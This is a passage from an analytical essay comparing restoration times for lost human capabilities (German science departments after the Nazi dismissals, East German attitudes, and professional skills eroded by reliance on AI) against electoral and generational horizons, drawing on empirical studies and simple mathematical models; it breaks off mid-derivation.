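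The estimates also compare German and Austrian departments only with one another. If a gifted young physicist went to Munich because Göttingen had declined, the gap between the two departments widened by more than Germany's total output fell. But anything that hurt all departments equally, such as damage to the country's reputation, does not show up in the comparison. The national loss could therefore have been smaller or larger than estimated.

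A reader of the Progress Forum post asked whether the effect would have been the same if the scientists had died of a disease instead of being driven out by their own government. The method controls for any stigma that attached to Germany as a whole, but not for any reluctance to join the departments from which the most scientists had been driven out.

Physical destruction can also cause human loss. The economist Mevlude Akbulut-Yuksel found that wartime destruction reduced the education of Germans who were then of school age, apparently because schools were destroyed and teachers were absent. People too old for school showed no such pattern. A city could rebuild a school in a few years, but by then the children who had missed their lessons were adults.

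Other countries show a similar contrast, though no single study of them covers both kinds of loss. Waldinger cites studies finding that bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam recovered fairly quickly, and that the German army's murder of Soviet Jews still affected growth, wages and politics in the places where they had lived. These were all extreme shocks, whereas expertise usually disappears more gradually. A slow decline, such as one caused by reliance on AI, might leave experienced people in place long enough to teach. Research facilities may also be harder to replace now than in the 1940s, because some fields depend on equipment as expensive as particle accelerators.

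### Whether recruiting from abroad would have helped

Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and most of the emigrants found posts at foreign universities, mainly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. Their expertise therefore survived abroad, and after 1945 German universities could in principle have tried to hire them back.

If leading scientists attract others, appointing a few of them might have restarted the process that the dismissals had stopped. Waldinger mentions the rise of New York University in the 1980s and 1990s, when it hired prominent academics to improve its standing. According to the newspaper report behind this example, that took a decade and $1 billion. The example is only an anecdote, and the German data measure the effects of losing leading scientists, not of hiring them.

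Some evidence also suggests that a supply of recruits is not enough for weakened departments to recover. When Breslau became part of Poland and Königsberg part of the Soviet Union, most of the scientists at the two cities' three universities had to find posts in what remained of Germany. Departments weakened by the dismissals could have hired the best of them but still lagged behind. Perhaps the group included too few outstanding scientists, or stronger departments hired them.

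Exiles would have been harder to recruit than refugees. A scientist who was 40 in 1933 was 52 when the war ended, often had a post and a family settled abroad, and had good reason to distrust the institution making the offer. By the early 1960s most scientists of that generation were close to retirement. Hiring from abroad can shorten a repair only if another country has kept the skill and the people who have it are still working and willing to come.

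### East and West German views of the state

A long repair needs voters as well as experts, and voters' expectations of the state can also outlast the institutions that shaped them. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) studied this in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, using an annual survey of the same German households. The 1997 and 2002 surveys included questions about who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. Respondents counted as favouring the state if they answered "only the state" or "mostly the state".

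In 1997, seven years after reunification, people who had lived in East Germany were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state than otherwise similar West Germans. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (2025) used the same five questions and estimated that, in 1997, East Germans differed more from West Germans on every question than Turkish immigrants in the West did.

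To attribute the gap to communism, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had to show that it did not exist before communism. The Allies' bargaining and the position of their armies had determined the border, not the wishes of the people on either side. Average incomes in the two areas had been almost identical before the war. The gap was also larger among people who had lived under communism for longer. It was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier.

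Migration may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. About 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, out of a peak population of 19.1 million, and those who disliked a powerful state may have been the most likely to go. If that were the whole explanation, the people who stayed should have kept their views after reunification, but many changed their minds between 1997 and 2002. Poverty explained only about a quarter of the gap, through the large transfers the East now received from the West.

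The gap had narrowed noticeably in five years, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that, at a constant pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification, between about 2010 and 2030. The abstract of the published article, *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (2007), gives the estimate as one to two generations.

### Why early progress misled the forecast

The survey repeated its questions in 2017. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that East Germans still favoured a larger role for the state than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed sharply. On support for the sick, the gap fell from about 18 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, but only to 9.8 by 2017. It would have closed in about 2011 at the 1997–2002 pace, but would close in 2115 at the 2002–2017 pace.

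At the later pace, agreement would take another 144 years after 2017 on support for the old and 208 years on support for people who need care. Agreement seemed near only on support for the unemployed, where the projected date was 2025. The distant dates are not reliable as predictions, because the changes behind them were too small to distinguish from chance. They show how much a forecast can depend on which years it starts from.

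The gap closed more slowly after 2002 because people almost stopped changing their minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had attributed about two-thirds of the early convergence to such changes and one-third to younger people replacing older ones. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap over the unemployed fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample, but by only 0.5 points among people who had answered in all three years.

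A made-up example shows the size of the error this can cause. Suppose a gap of 16 points has two equal parts, one that halves every three years and one that halves every 50. After t years the gap is

G = 8 × 2^(−t/3) + 8 × 2^(−t/50)

It falls to 10 points in the first five years, a drop that mostly reflects the part that fades quickly. It is still 7 points in year 13, when a straight-line projection from those first five years would have it disappear, and 4 points in year 50.

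Repairs can mislead in the same way. A ministry rebuilding a bridge inspectorate can soon reopen offices and fill posts, and might then forecast that the work will be complete in a few years. But the judgement that inspectors acquire through long practice would return much more slowly. The German science departments likewise returned to full size but not to their former output.

Slowing convergence also weakens part of the case that communism caused the whole gap. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, whose criticism Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln discuss, found that East and West differed in some respects before the division, and argued that the people who left the East were not typical. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that individuals' views did converge and that the gap grows with years spent under communism. This is a good reason to think the regime had an effect. But older differences or selective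 migration would also leave a remaining gap that hardly changes within individuals.

Some attitudes have converged more than others. *How to explain the German East–West divide* (2026) cites research showing that East and West Germans no longer differ over the legitimacy of democracy in general, but that East Germans are less satisfied with how it works and trust state institutions less.

### Attitudes that children inherit

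The East German studies measure how long an effect persists, not how long a repair takes. Wanting the state to support the sick is not damage, nobody ran a programme to reverse it, and there is no agreed level to which opinion should return. Some of the convergence happened because West Germans became more favourable to the state on all five questions between 1997 and 2017.

The studies are still relevant to the generational version of the horizon test, because if each generation formed its views afresh, changed attitudes would not outlast the generation that held them. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln tested this on almost 900 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided country. Those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the East made no detectable difference, so these views seem to have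 come from parents more than from neighbours or schools.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap among older people. On the other three questions, the difference between children of eastern and western parents was small enough to be chance. An earlier study by Svallfors, using a different survey from 1990 to 2006, found that eastern and western attitudes converged quickly and did not differ among younger people.

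If parents pass on such expectations, a repair that takes longer than a generation may lose less support than expected as its first supporters die. People who once relied on a lost service could raise children who think the state should provide it, even if those children have never used it. But after a long interruption, parents who have learned to manage without the service could raise children who see no need for it, which would weaken support for the repair.

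## Skills lost through reliance on AI, and the time needed to regain them

Reliance on AI can remove skill while everyone keeps their job and the work still gets done. This can be harder to notice than the sudden, forced loss of scientists from German universities. The missing skill may become apparent only when the AI is unavailable or makes a mistake that nobody catches.

How long repair takes depends on who lacks the skill and whether they ever had it. A bridge inspector who has let software examine the photographs for five years may be out of practice (deskilling), but can start practising again. A graduate who joined after the software arrived may never have learned to find a crack unaided (never-skilling), and so needs the whole training. If the inspectorate has nobody left who can train the graduate or tell whether the software is right, it must rebuild its ability to teach and check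 work before it can train anyone.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms deskilling and never-skilling to medical training, and adds "mis-skilling" for a flawed skill that looks like a real one. The same person can be exposed to more than one of these losses. For example, an experienced programmer becomes a learner again when using an unfamiliar software library (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). Most experiments on AI and skill have tested people learning something new, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling.

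### Endoscopists working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only examinations done without AI, at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

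Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that these 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. If AI caused the fall, it weakened a well-practised skill within three months.

Zhou gives several reasons to doubt that it did. Nobody assigned the before and after periods at random, and the patients differed between them. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that these secondary results are hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have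 risen slightly if the doctors' skill had stayed the same.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested this differently in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

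| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Budzyń and colleagues had tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI.

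The study by Pedersen and colleagues comes closest to measuring how long it takes to regain a skill lost through AI, but it has two weaknesses. First, they did not test anyone unaided during the AI phase, so they could not show that the doctors had lost any skill to recover. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that they had not relied on it much. Second, there were only six experienced doctors, so the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

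A longer study also found no general decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes three years of examinations by 53 endoscopists. Those who already had high detection rates continued to improve when they worked without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so AI might have slowed some doctors' improvement without causing a visible fall in their detection rates.

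### Learners tested without AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a Turkish high school in which some students practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students without AI, but they scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and they did not do worse on the exam. According to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers' explanation is that students with the standard chatbot relied on it for solutions and did not learn the underlying concepts well enough.

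In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete exercises with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, that half averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a person needs to check an AI's code.

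Scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations averaged above 65%, while those who delegated most of the work averaged below 40%. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that there were only five people in the first group and four in the second. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

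In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave larger groups of adults a series of fraction problems. They let some participants use GPT-5, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while the others solved 74%. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI had helped some weak participants pass. When the researchers based exclusions on a test taken without AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

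The fall was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the session lasted about 15 minutes and pay did not depend on correct answers. Some people may have known how to solve the problems but been less willing to try.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave participants logic puzzles and made AI help cheaper for some than for others. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Judging participants by their results with AI also overestimated how well they would do without it. An employer who looks only at assisted work could likewise overestimate what its staff can do alone.

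#### Experiments in which learners gained

AI does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading. But among those who had AI draft the essay, the improvement in essay quality disappeared when they had to write unaided.

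The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that law students in a University of Minnesota trial who used AI early in a task did better later without it. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers for three months, then tested all of them without it. The Signal, a newsletter on AI, reports that the lawyers who had used AI did better by 0.32 standard deviations on average. The gain was concentrated among senior lawyers. Junior lawyers who had used AI were more likely to do well than those who had not, but also more likely to do badly.

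*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results: AI can replace a learner's practice or support it, and the finished work looks much the same either way. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved their ratings slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear sign of this among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt, which could also indicate a better programmer. Still, people may keep practising if they expect to be tested without AI.

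### How few researchers measured recovery

To measure a restoration time, researchers would have to show that people had lost a skill, take the AI away, and test them repeatedly until they regained it. None of these studies did all three.

| Study | When participants worked without AI | Result | Was recovery measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | While still using AI on other patients | Worse | No |
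| Pedersen and colleagues | After AI was gone | No significant change | Partly, since nobody had first shown a loss |
| Bastani and colleagues | In an exam after practice | Worse with the standard chatbot | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Immediately | Worse | No |
| Liu and colleagues | In the same session | Worse | No |
| Wu and colleagues | After AI access ended | Worse among those who had asked for help | No |
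| Contractor and Reyes | Immediately and a week later | Better | No loss to recover from |
| Autor and colleagues | After three months of access | Better on average | No loss on average |

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also concludes that recent experiments on mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves show a lasting loss of skill. Longer studies are not necessarily better. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. They had no comparison group, and they accept that six months is too short to show whether any decline reverses.

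In 2023, Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to be blocked in the country for about four weeks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced programmers in Italy worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. These results offer limited reassurance because ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost much skill by relying on it.

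### How quickly an old skill returns

Older research on memory and flying gives a rough idea of how long deskilled people would need. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that relearning a forgotten list took less time than learning it had. The proportion of time saved, s, measures how much of the original learning survives. If the original training took T, relearning takes

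(1 − s)T

Suppose a bridge inspector trained for three years and retains 80% of that learning after a period of disuse. Relearning the rest would take about seven months. The 80% is only an illustration. Ebbinghaus saved about a fifth of the time when he relearned lists of nonsense syllables after a month, but professionals practise their skills far more thoroughly than people practise such lists.

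Pilots are a closer comparison, because autopilots have done much of their work for decades. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. In a 1998 review of skill decay, Winfred Arthur and colleagues also found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

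Regulators assume that pilots can regain their skills quickly after a short break. Under American rules, an airline pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days can requalify by making them under supervision, often in a simulator. The rule reflects regulators' judgement about recent practice and does not measure how fast skill returns. It also applies to people who have flown for years and have an instructor available.

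Experienced people who have partly stopped practising therefore seem likely to need weeks to months to regain a skill, or perhaps a year or more if it is mostly judgement and the gap has been long. The pilots' retention of manual skills may be too optimistic a guide, because most of the skills that AI takes over are cognitive. Even so, a government or employer could usually restore the lost skills within one electoral term if it starts before the experienced people retire.

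### Entrants who never learn

A profession can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if newcomers stop learning it. Robotic surgery is an early example. Yao cites the management researcher Matthew Beane, who found that once an expert surgeon could operate alone from a console, trainees took part less and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to practise.

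Students now seem to practise less. FutureEd, an American education research centre, describes a study of mathematics exercises from 2023 to late 2025. Time spent on word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, fell by 31% in high school and 27% in college, while time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same. But AI can also be part of good training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six people, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently than those who had trained without it.

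#### Fewer first jobs

Many people learn a profession mainly in their first job, so a fall in hiring could do more damage than bad study habits. In an August 2025 analysis of American payroll records, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same highly exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

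AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive for several years. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firms, which rules out causes that affected a whole firm equally but not those that fell mainly on junior staff in exposed jobs. For example, a firm that expects lean years may stop recruiting programmers but keep those it has. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations, though they studied workers of all ages.

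Students may be turning away from computing before the evidence is settled. *Vibe Coding* reports that enrolment in four-year American computing degrees fell by 8.1% in 2025–26, the steepest fall of any field, and by 11.2% in computer science narrowly defined. Coding bootcamps, which offer short courses for beginners, have also shrunk. If students leave because they expect no jobs, employers who later want to hire juniors again will find fewer of them.

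The effects take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030–2035. Employers can therefore cut junior posts for several years without running short of senior staff, and a government would see little reason to intervene.

#### A missing cohort

Suppose a profession normally takes the same number of trainees every year. They start at 22, train for twelve years and retire at 65, so each works for 31 years after qualifying. The profession stops taking trainees in year 0 and starts again in year 10.

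For the first twelve years nothing seems wrong, because people already in training continue to qualify. No one new qualifies from year 12, two years after the freeze ends, until year 22. By then the profession has lost ten of its 31 working cohorts, about a third of its members.

If intake only returns to normal, nobody ever replaces the missing cohorts. The gap closes in year 53, when the last of the missing people would have retired. To close it sooner, the profession has to train extra people. If F is the length of the freeze, L the length of training, and e the extra intake as a share of the normal one, the number of qualified people returns to normal

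R = L + F/e

years after training restarts, provided this happens before the missing people would have begun to retire.

| Intake after the freeze | Numbers back to normal | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Year 53 | 43 years |
| 50% above normal | Year 42 | 32 years |
| Double | Year 32 | 22 years |

The missing cohort is therefore replaced 22 years after training restarts if the profession can double its intake, and 32 years after if it can increase its intake by only 50%. Both estimates are optimistic. If intake doubled with a third of the practitioners gone, each remaining practitioner would at the worst point have more than two and a half times as many trainees as before the freeze. In year 32, when the number of practitioners looks normal again, the profession would have almost nobody with 10 to 20 years' experience, the group it usually draws its senior staff from.

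Twelve years is a long training period, similar to that of some medical specialists. If a job takes three years to learn, doubling intake after a ten-year freeze would repair the loss in 13 years. That is still longer than two five-year terms, mostly because the freeze lasted so long.

### Organisations that can no longer teach or check

In 2018, the information systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting firm that had relied on software to keep its clients' records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, it found that its accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves. In a later analysis, the researchers described a vicious circle in which reliance on the software made staff complacent, so they checked its output less and understood the work less. Neither the staff nor their managers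 noticed this loss of understanding for years.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls the early stage of this process "capability masking". Managers see good output and assume the organisation still has the skill behind it, so they hire fewer people and lose those who could have trained others. Rohde's argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but Wu and colleagues' results support its starting point, since performance with AI overstated people's skill without it.

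In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues, citing Rinta-Kahila's case, that organisations wrongly expect human ability to return by itself after they withdraw an AI system. There is little evidence about what happens to that ability after the withdrawal. Amazon abandoned an experimental AI recruiting tool after finding that it was biased against women, but Frimpong notes that no independent account shows how the tool had affected recruiters' judgement.

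Other accountants still knew how to handle fixed assets, so a firm like the one in Rinta-Kahila's case study could hire one or send its staff on a course. A whole profession that lost a skill might not have these options. A few months to a few years seems a reasonable guess for a firm's recovery, but the case study provides no measured figure because it did not test anyone's skill before and after.

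If every firm uses similar software, there may be nobody with the skill left to hire. Suppose a profession takes twelve years to learn, and a country with no one left to teach it sends trainees abroad. They return after twelve years, need perhaps five years of practice before they can teach, and then take twelve years to train their first students. The country would need about 29 years to produce its first specialist trained at home, and only if another country had kept the skill. The German science departments could recruit from elsewhere and were still behind after 35 years.

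AI might shorten the time needed to regain a skill. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani's experiment did not harm exam results, and students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with AI than without it. A profession that wants to regain a skill as a precaution could use AI to teach it. But someone competent would still have to check the teaching, and an AI tutor would not help if people needed the skill because AI had become unavailable or untrustworthy.

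### Restoration times against the two horizons

None of these restoration times comes from directly measuring people as they regained a skill lost through AI. The table compares them with an electoral horizon of two to five years and a generational horizon of 25 to 30 years.

| Loss | Restoration time | Basis | Longer than the electoral horizon? | Longer than the generational horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
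| Deskilling of experienced people | Weeks to months, perhaps a year or more | Inferred from pilots and research on relearning, with weak support from Pedersen and colleagues | No | No |
| Never-skilling, ten missing cohorts, three-year training | 13 years | Calculated, with doubled intake | Yes | No |
| Never-skilling, ten missing cohorts, twelve-year training | 22 to 32 years | Calculated, with intake 50–100% above normal | Yes | Only if intake rises slowly |
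| One organisation can't teach or check, but others can | Months to a few years | Inferred from Rinta-Kahila's case | Usually not | No |
| A whole country can't teach a twelve-year profession | 29 years | Calculated, with teachers available abroad | Yes | Borderline |

The same decline can move down this table if nobody acts. In the early years of reliance on AI, most of the people affected are experienced workers who could regain the skill within months. As they retire, people who never had the skill make up more of the profession, and eventually nobody is left to teach it. A delay of 20 years could turn a repair that fits within one term of government into one that takes a generation. The horizon test ignores such delays, so its result stays reassuring as long as the experienced people remain, even if nobody intends to use them.

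### Skills that are not worth restoring

Many people who rely on AI would say they don't need the old skill back. Few people regret that engineers no longer use slide rules. By Verbruggen's functional standard, a country whose software finds every crack in its bridges has lost nothing, because the bridges are as safe as before. Retraining inspectors to find cracks by eye would cost money and might make inspection worse.

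The argument that people no longer need the skills AI has taken over is right about many skills, and about more of them as AI improves. It is weakest where people still need the skill to supervise the AI. Yao accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that this no longer holds when the AI is absent or makes errors that only an expert would catch. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study showed the largest losses on this kind of task. A country might therefore let its inspectors forget how to measure cracks by hand, but keep enough people who can tell when the software has missed one.

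People can also misjudge which skills they will need. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem obsolete. It brought the course back in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy could disable the satellites. Restoring it was easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

Keeping a small reserve of skilled people can cost much less than keeping a full profession. If a profession that normally takes 100 trainees a year had taken ten a year during the ten-year freeze instead of none, it would still have run short of staff, but it would have had some teachers and senior people of every age. Individual employers have little reason to pay for a reserve, since the people they train can leave for a competitor, so a government or professional body would probably have to pay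 for it.

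## Mathematical models of whether a population can stop depending on AI

No study has followed a profession that relies on AI long enough to see whether its members could go back to working without AI. Several researchers have instead built mathematical models of how people's skill and their use of AI affect each other. Such a model can show which assumptions lead to lasting dependence, but not whether those assumptions are true. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which presents one of these models, calls irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

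### Why returning is harder than adopting

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which everyone does the same task, with or without AI. Suppose they are bridge inspectors. An inspector who works without AI produces work worth s, the inspector's skill on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (an expert). An inspector who uses AI produces work worth b, whatever their skill.

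Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

- **Without AI:** ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- **With AI:** ds/dt = −φs

Here λ is the speed of relearning and φ is the speed of fading. Each inspector occasionally looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the inspector may copy them, and is more likely to if the colleague's work is worth more. Inspectors see only what a colleague achieves now, and don't work out what they would achieve themselves after switching.

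Suppose everyone starts as an expert and one inspector tries AI. Colleagues tend to copy this inspector only if b is greater than 1, so AI spreads only if work done with it is worth more than an expert's. The speeds of learning and fading don't matter at this stage.

Suppose everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, and then one inspector, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using AI. The holdout starts with no skill, improves with practice, and may give up at any time. Any colleague who copies the holdout also starts with no skill. Unaided work therefore spreads only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b.

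That average is easy to calculate if people copy each other almost at random. After time t, a holdout's skill is 1 − e^(−λt). If holdouts give up at a rate k, their average skill while holding out is

λ/(λ + k)

One unit of time is the average interval between an inspector's decisions. In Lambiotte's main example, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.5, which gives an average of 0.29. If people pay more attention to results, the least skilled holdouts give up soonest, and the average rises to 0.32.

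A population of experts therefore adopts AI only if b is above 1, but a dependent population stops depending on it only if b is below 0.32. Between these values, neither population changes. If AI work is worth 0.6, for example, inspectors who never adopted it keep producing work worth 1, while those who depend on it keep producing work worth 0.6.

### What the speed of fading changes

The speed of fading, φ, does not appear in the formula for a holdout's skill because a holdout has already lost the skill. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts in simulated populations of 10,000 AI users. Making skills fade four times as fast did not change the value of b at which the holdouts stopped succeeding. The outcome depends on how much a holdout can relearn before giving up. Doubling the speed of relearning to 0.4 raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49.

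How fast skills fade affects how easily a mixed population tips into dependence. With b at 0.6, the tipping point is 71% AI users if skills fade half as fast as people relearn them, and 48% if they fade twice as fast. These figures assume that people's skills have already adjusted to the way they work.

The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% AI users and an average skill of 0.6. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it. Populations were more likely to return to unaided work if the skilled people were those still working unaided, because their colleagues could see good unaided work and copy it. A given amount of skill had about three times as much influence among unaided workers as among AI users. A ministry that measured only the average skill of its inspectors could miss this difference.

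This suggests that training for people who give up AI would speed up relearning and make a return possible at higher values of b. AI tools that keep their users mentally engaged would slow the loss of skill, but in this model they would not move the point of return.

### How a temporary advantage can leave lasting dependence

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary improvement in AI, such as a period of low prices. The populations began with mostly experts, few AI users and b at 0.6. In this version, people choose a way of working at random in 2% of their decisions, so there are always a few AI users to copy. Lambiotte then raised b to 1.2 for a while and lowered it back to 0.6.

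When the improvement lasted 15 units of time, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent on AI. At 16 units, 30% did, and at 17, all did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the critical period is roughly four months. It ranged from 37 units when skills faded slowly to 11 when they faded fast.

The horizon test would not detect this kind of dependence. With λ at 0.2, someone who stops using AI regains 90% of full skill in 11.5 units, or about 12 weeks if a unit is a week. Almost any government could complete a 12-week repair before the next election. Yet the population stays dependent because hardly anyone stops using AI and stays off it. Restoring Black voting rights in Mississippi was similarly quick once it began, but it took generations to begin.

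The inspectors in the model are trapped partly because they don't look ahead. With b at 0.6, an inspector who gives up AI does worse than an AI user for about 4.6 weeks, then does better, and makes up the early loss after about 11 weeks, so anyone who planned further ahead would have reason to return to unaided work. People sometimes plan that far ahead, and a regulator could require unaided practice. The model therefore fits freelancers who copy one another better than it fits a licensed profession. Lambiotte describes forward-looking decisions as a natural extension of the work.

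It also does not imply that people could never recover if AI disappeared. Without AI, b would be zero, well below the point of return, and unaided work would spread. When b is above 1, dependence is not obviously a loss, provided the AI keeps working. Dependence is troubling when AI gets worse or more expensive after people have come to rely on it, or when it was never as good as an expert.

Other features can weaken the trap. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model in which AI work loses value as more people produce it, because the results become alike. The population has two stable states only if the loss of skill outweighs this loss of originality. If people rarely change how they work, the population can return from dependence more easily, but it can also split into highly skilled people and people who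 depend on AI. More varied AI output would make widespread use harder to reverse, since it would remove one reason to stop. Lambiotte also finds that the range of values with two stable states shrinks if AI works better for skilled users, because AI then helps people less as their skill fades.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the figures of 0.32 and four months are illustrative. The result most likely to hold more generally is that people can adopt AI quickly but have difficulty giving it up, even if each person could relearn the skill fairly fast.

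### How long recovery takes from almost nothing

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about relearning. In Lambiotte's model, a beginner learns fastest at the start, but Park and colleagues assume that learning requires existing skill, so a population that has lost almost all its skill relearns very slowly at first. Their assumption seems to better describe a profession that has lost its teachers.

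Their equation for skill, with s again running from 0 to 1, is

ds/dt = a(s + e)(1 − s)(1 − D) − fsD

D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, a is the learning rate, and f is the forgetting rate. The small number e is residual skill, which lets people start learning again even when s is zero. People learn only from the work they still do, and forget in proportion to the share they delegate.

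Park and colleagues conclude that recovery from near zero takes about 1/(a·e) units of time, but their own equation gives a much shorter time. With a at 0.05 and e at 0.01, they estimate that regaining half of full skill would take about 2,000 units, "far exceeding institutional planning horizons". That estimate would strongly support the horizon test if it were correct.

To see this, suppose people stop using AI completely, so that D is 0. The equation becomes

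ds/[(s + e)(1 − s)] = a dt

The left side splits into two simpler fractions:

1/[(s + e)(1 − s)] = [1/(s + e) + 1/(1 − s)]/(1 + e)

Integrating from zero skill to a target h gives the recovery time:

t = ln[(h + e)/(e(1 − h))]/(a(1 + e))

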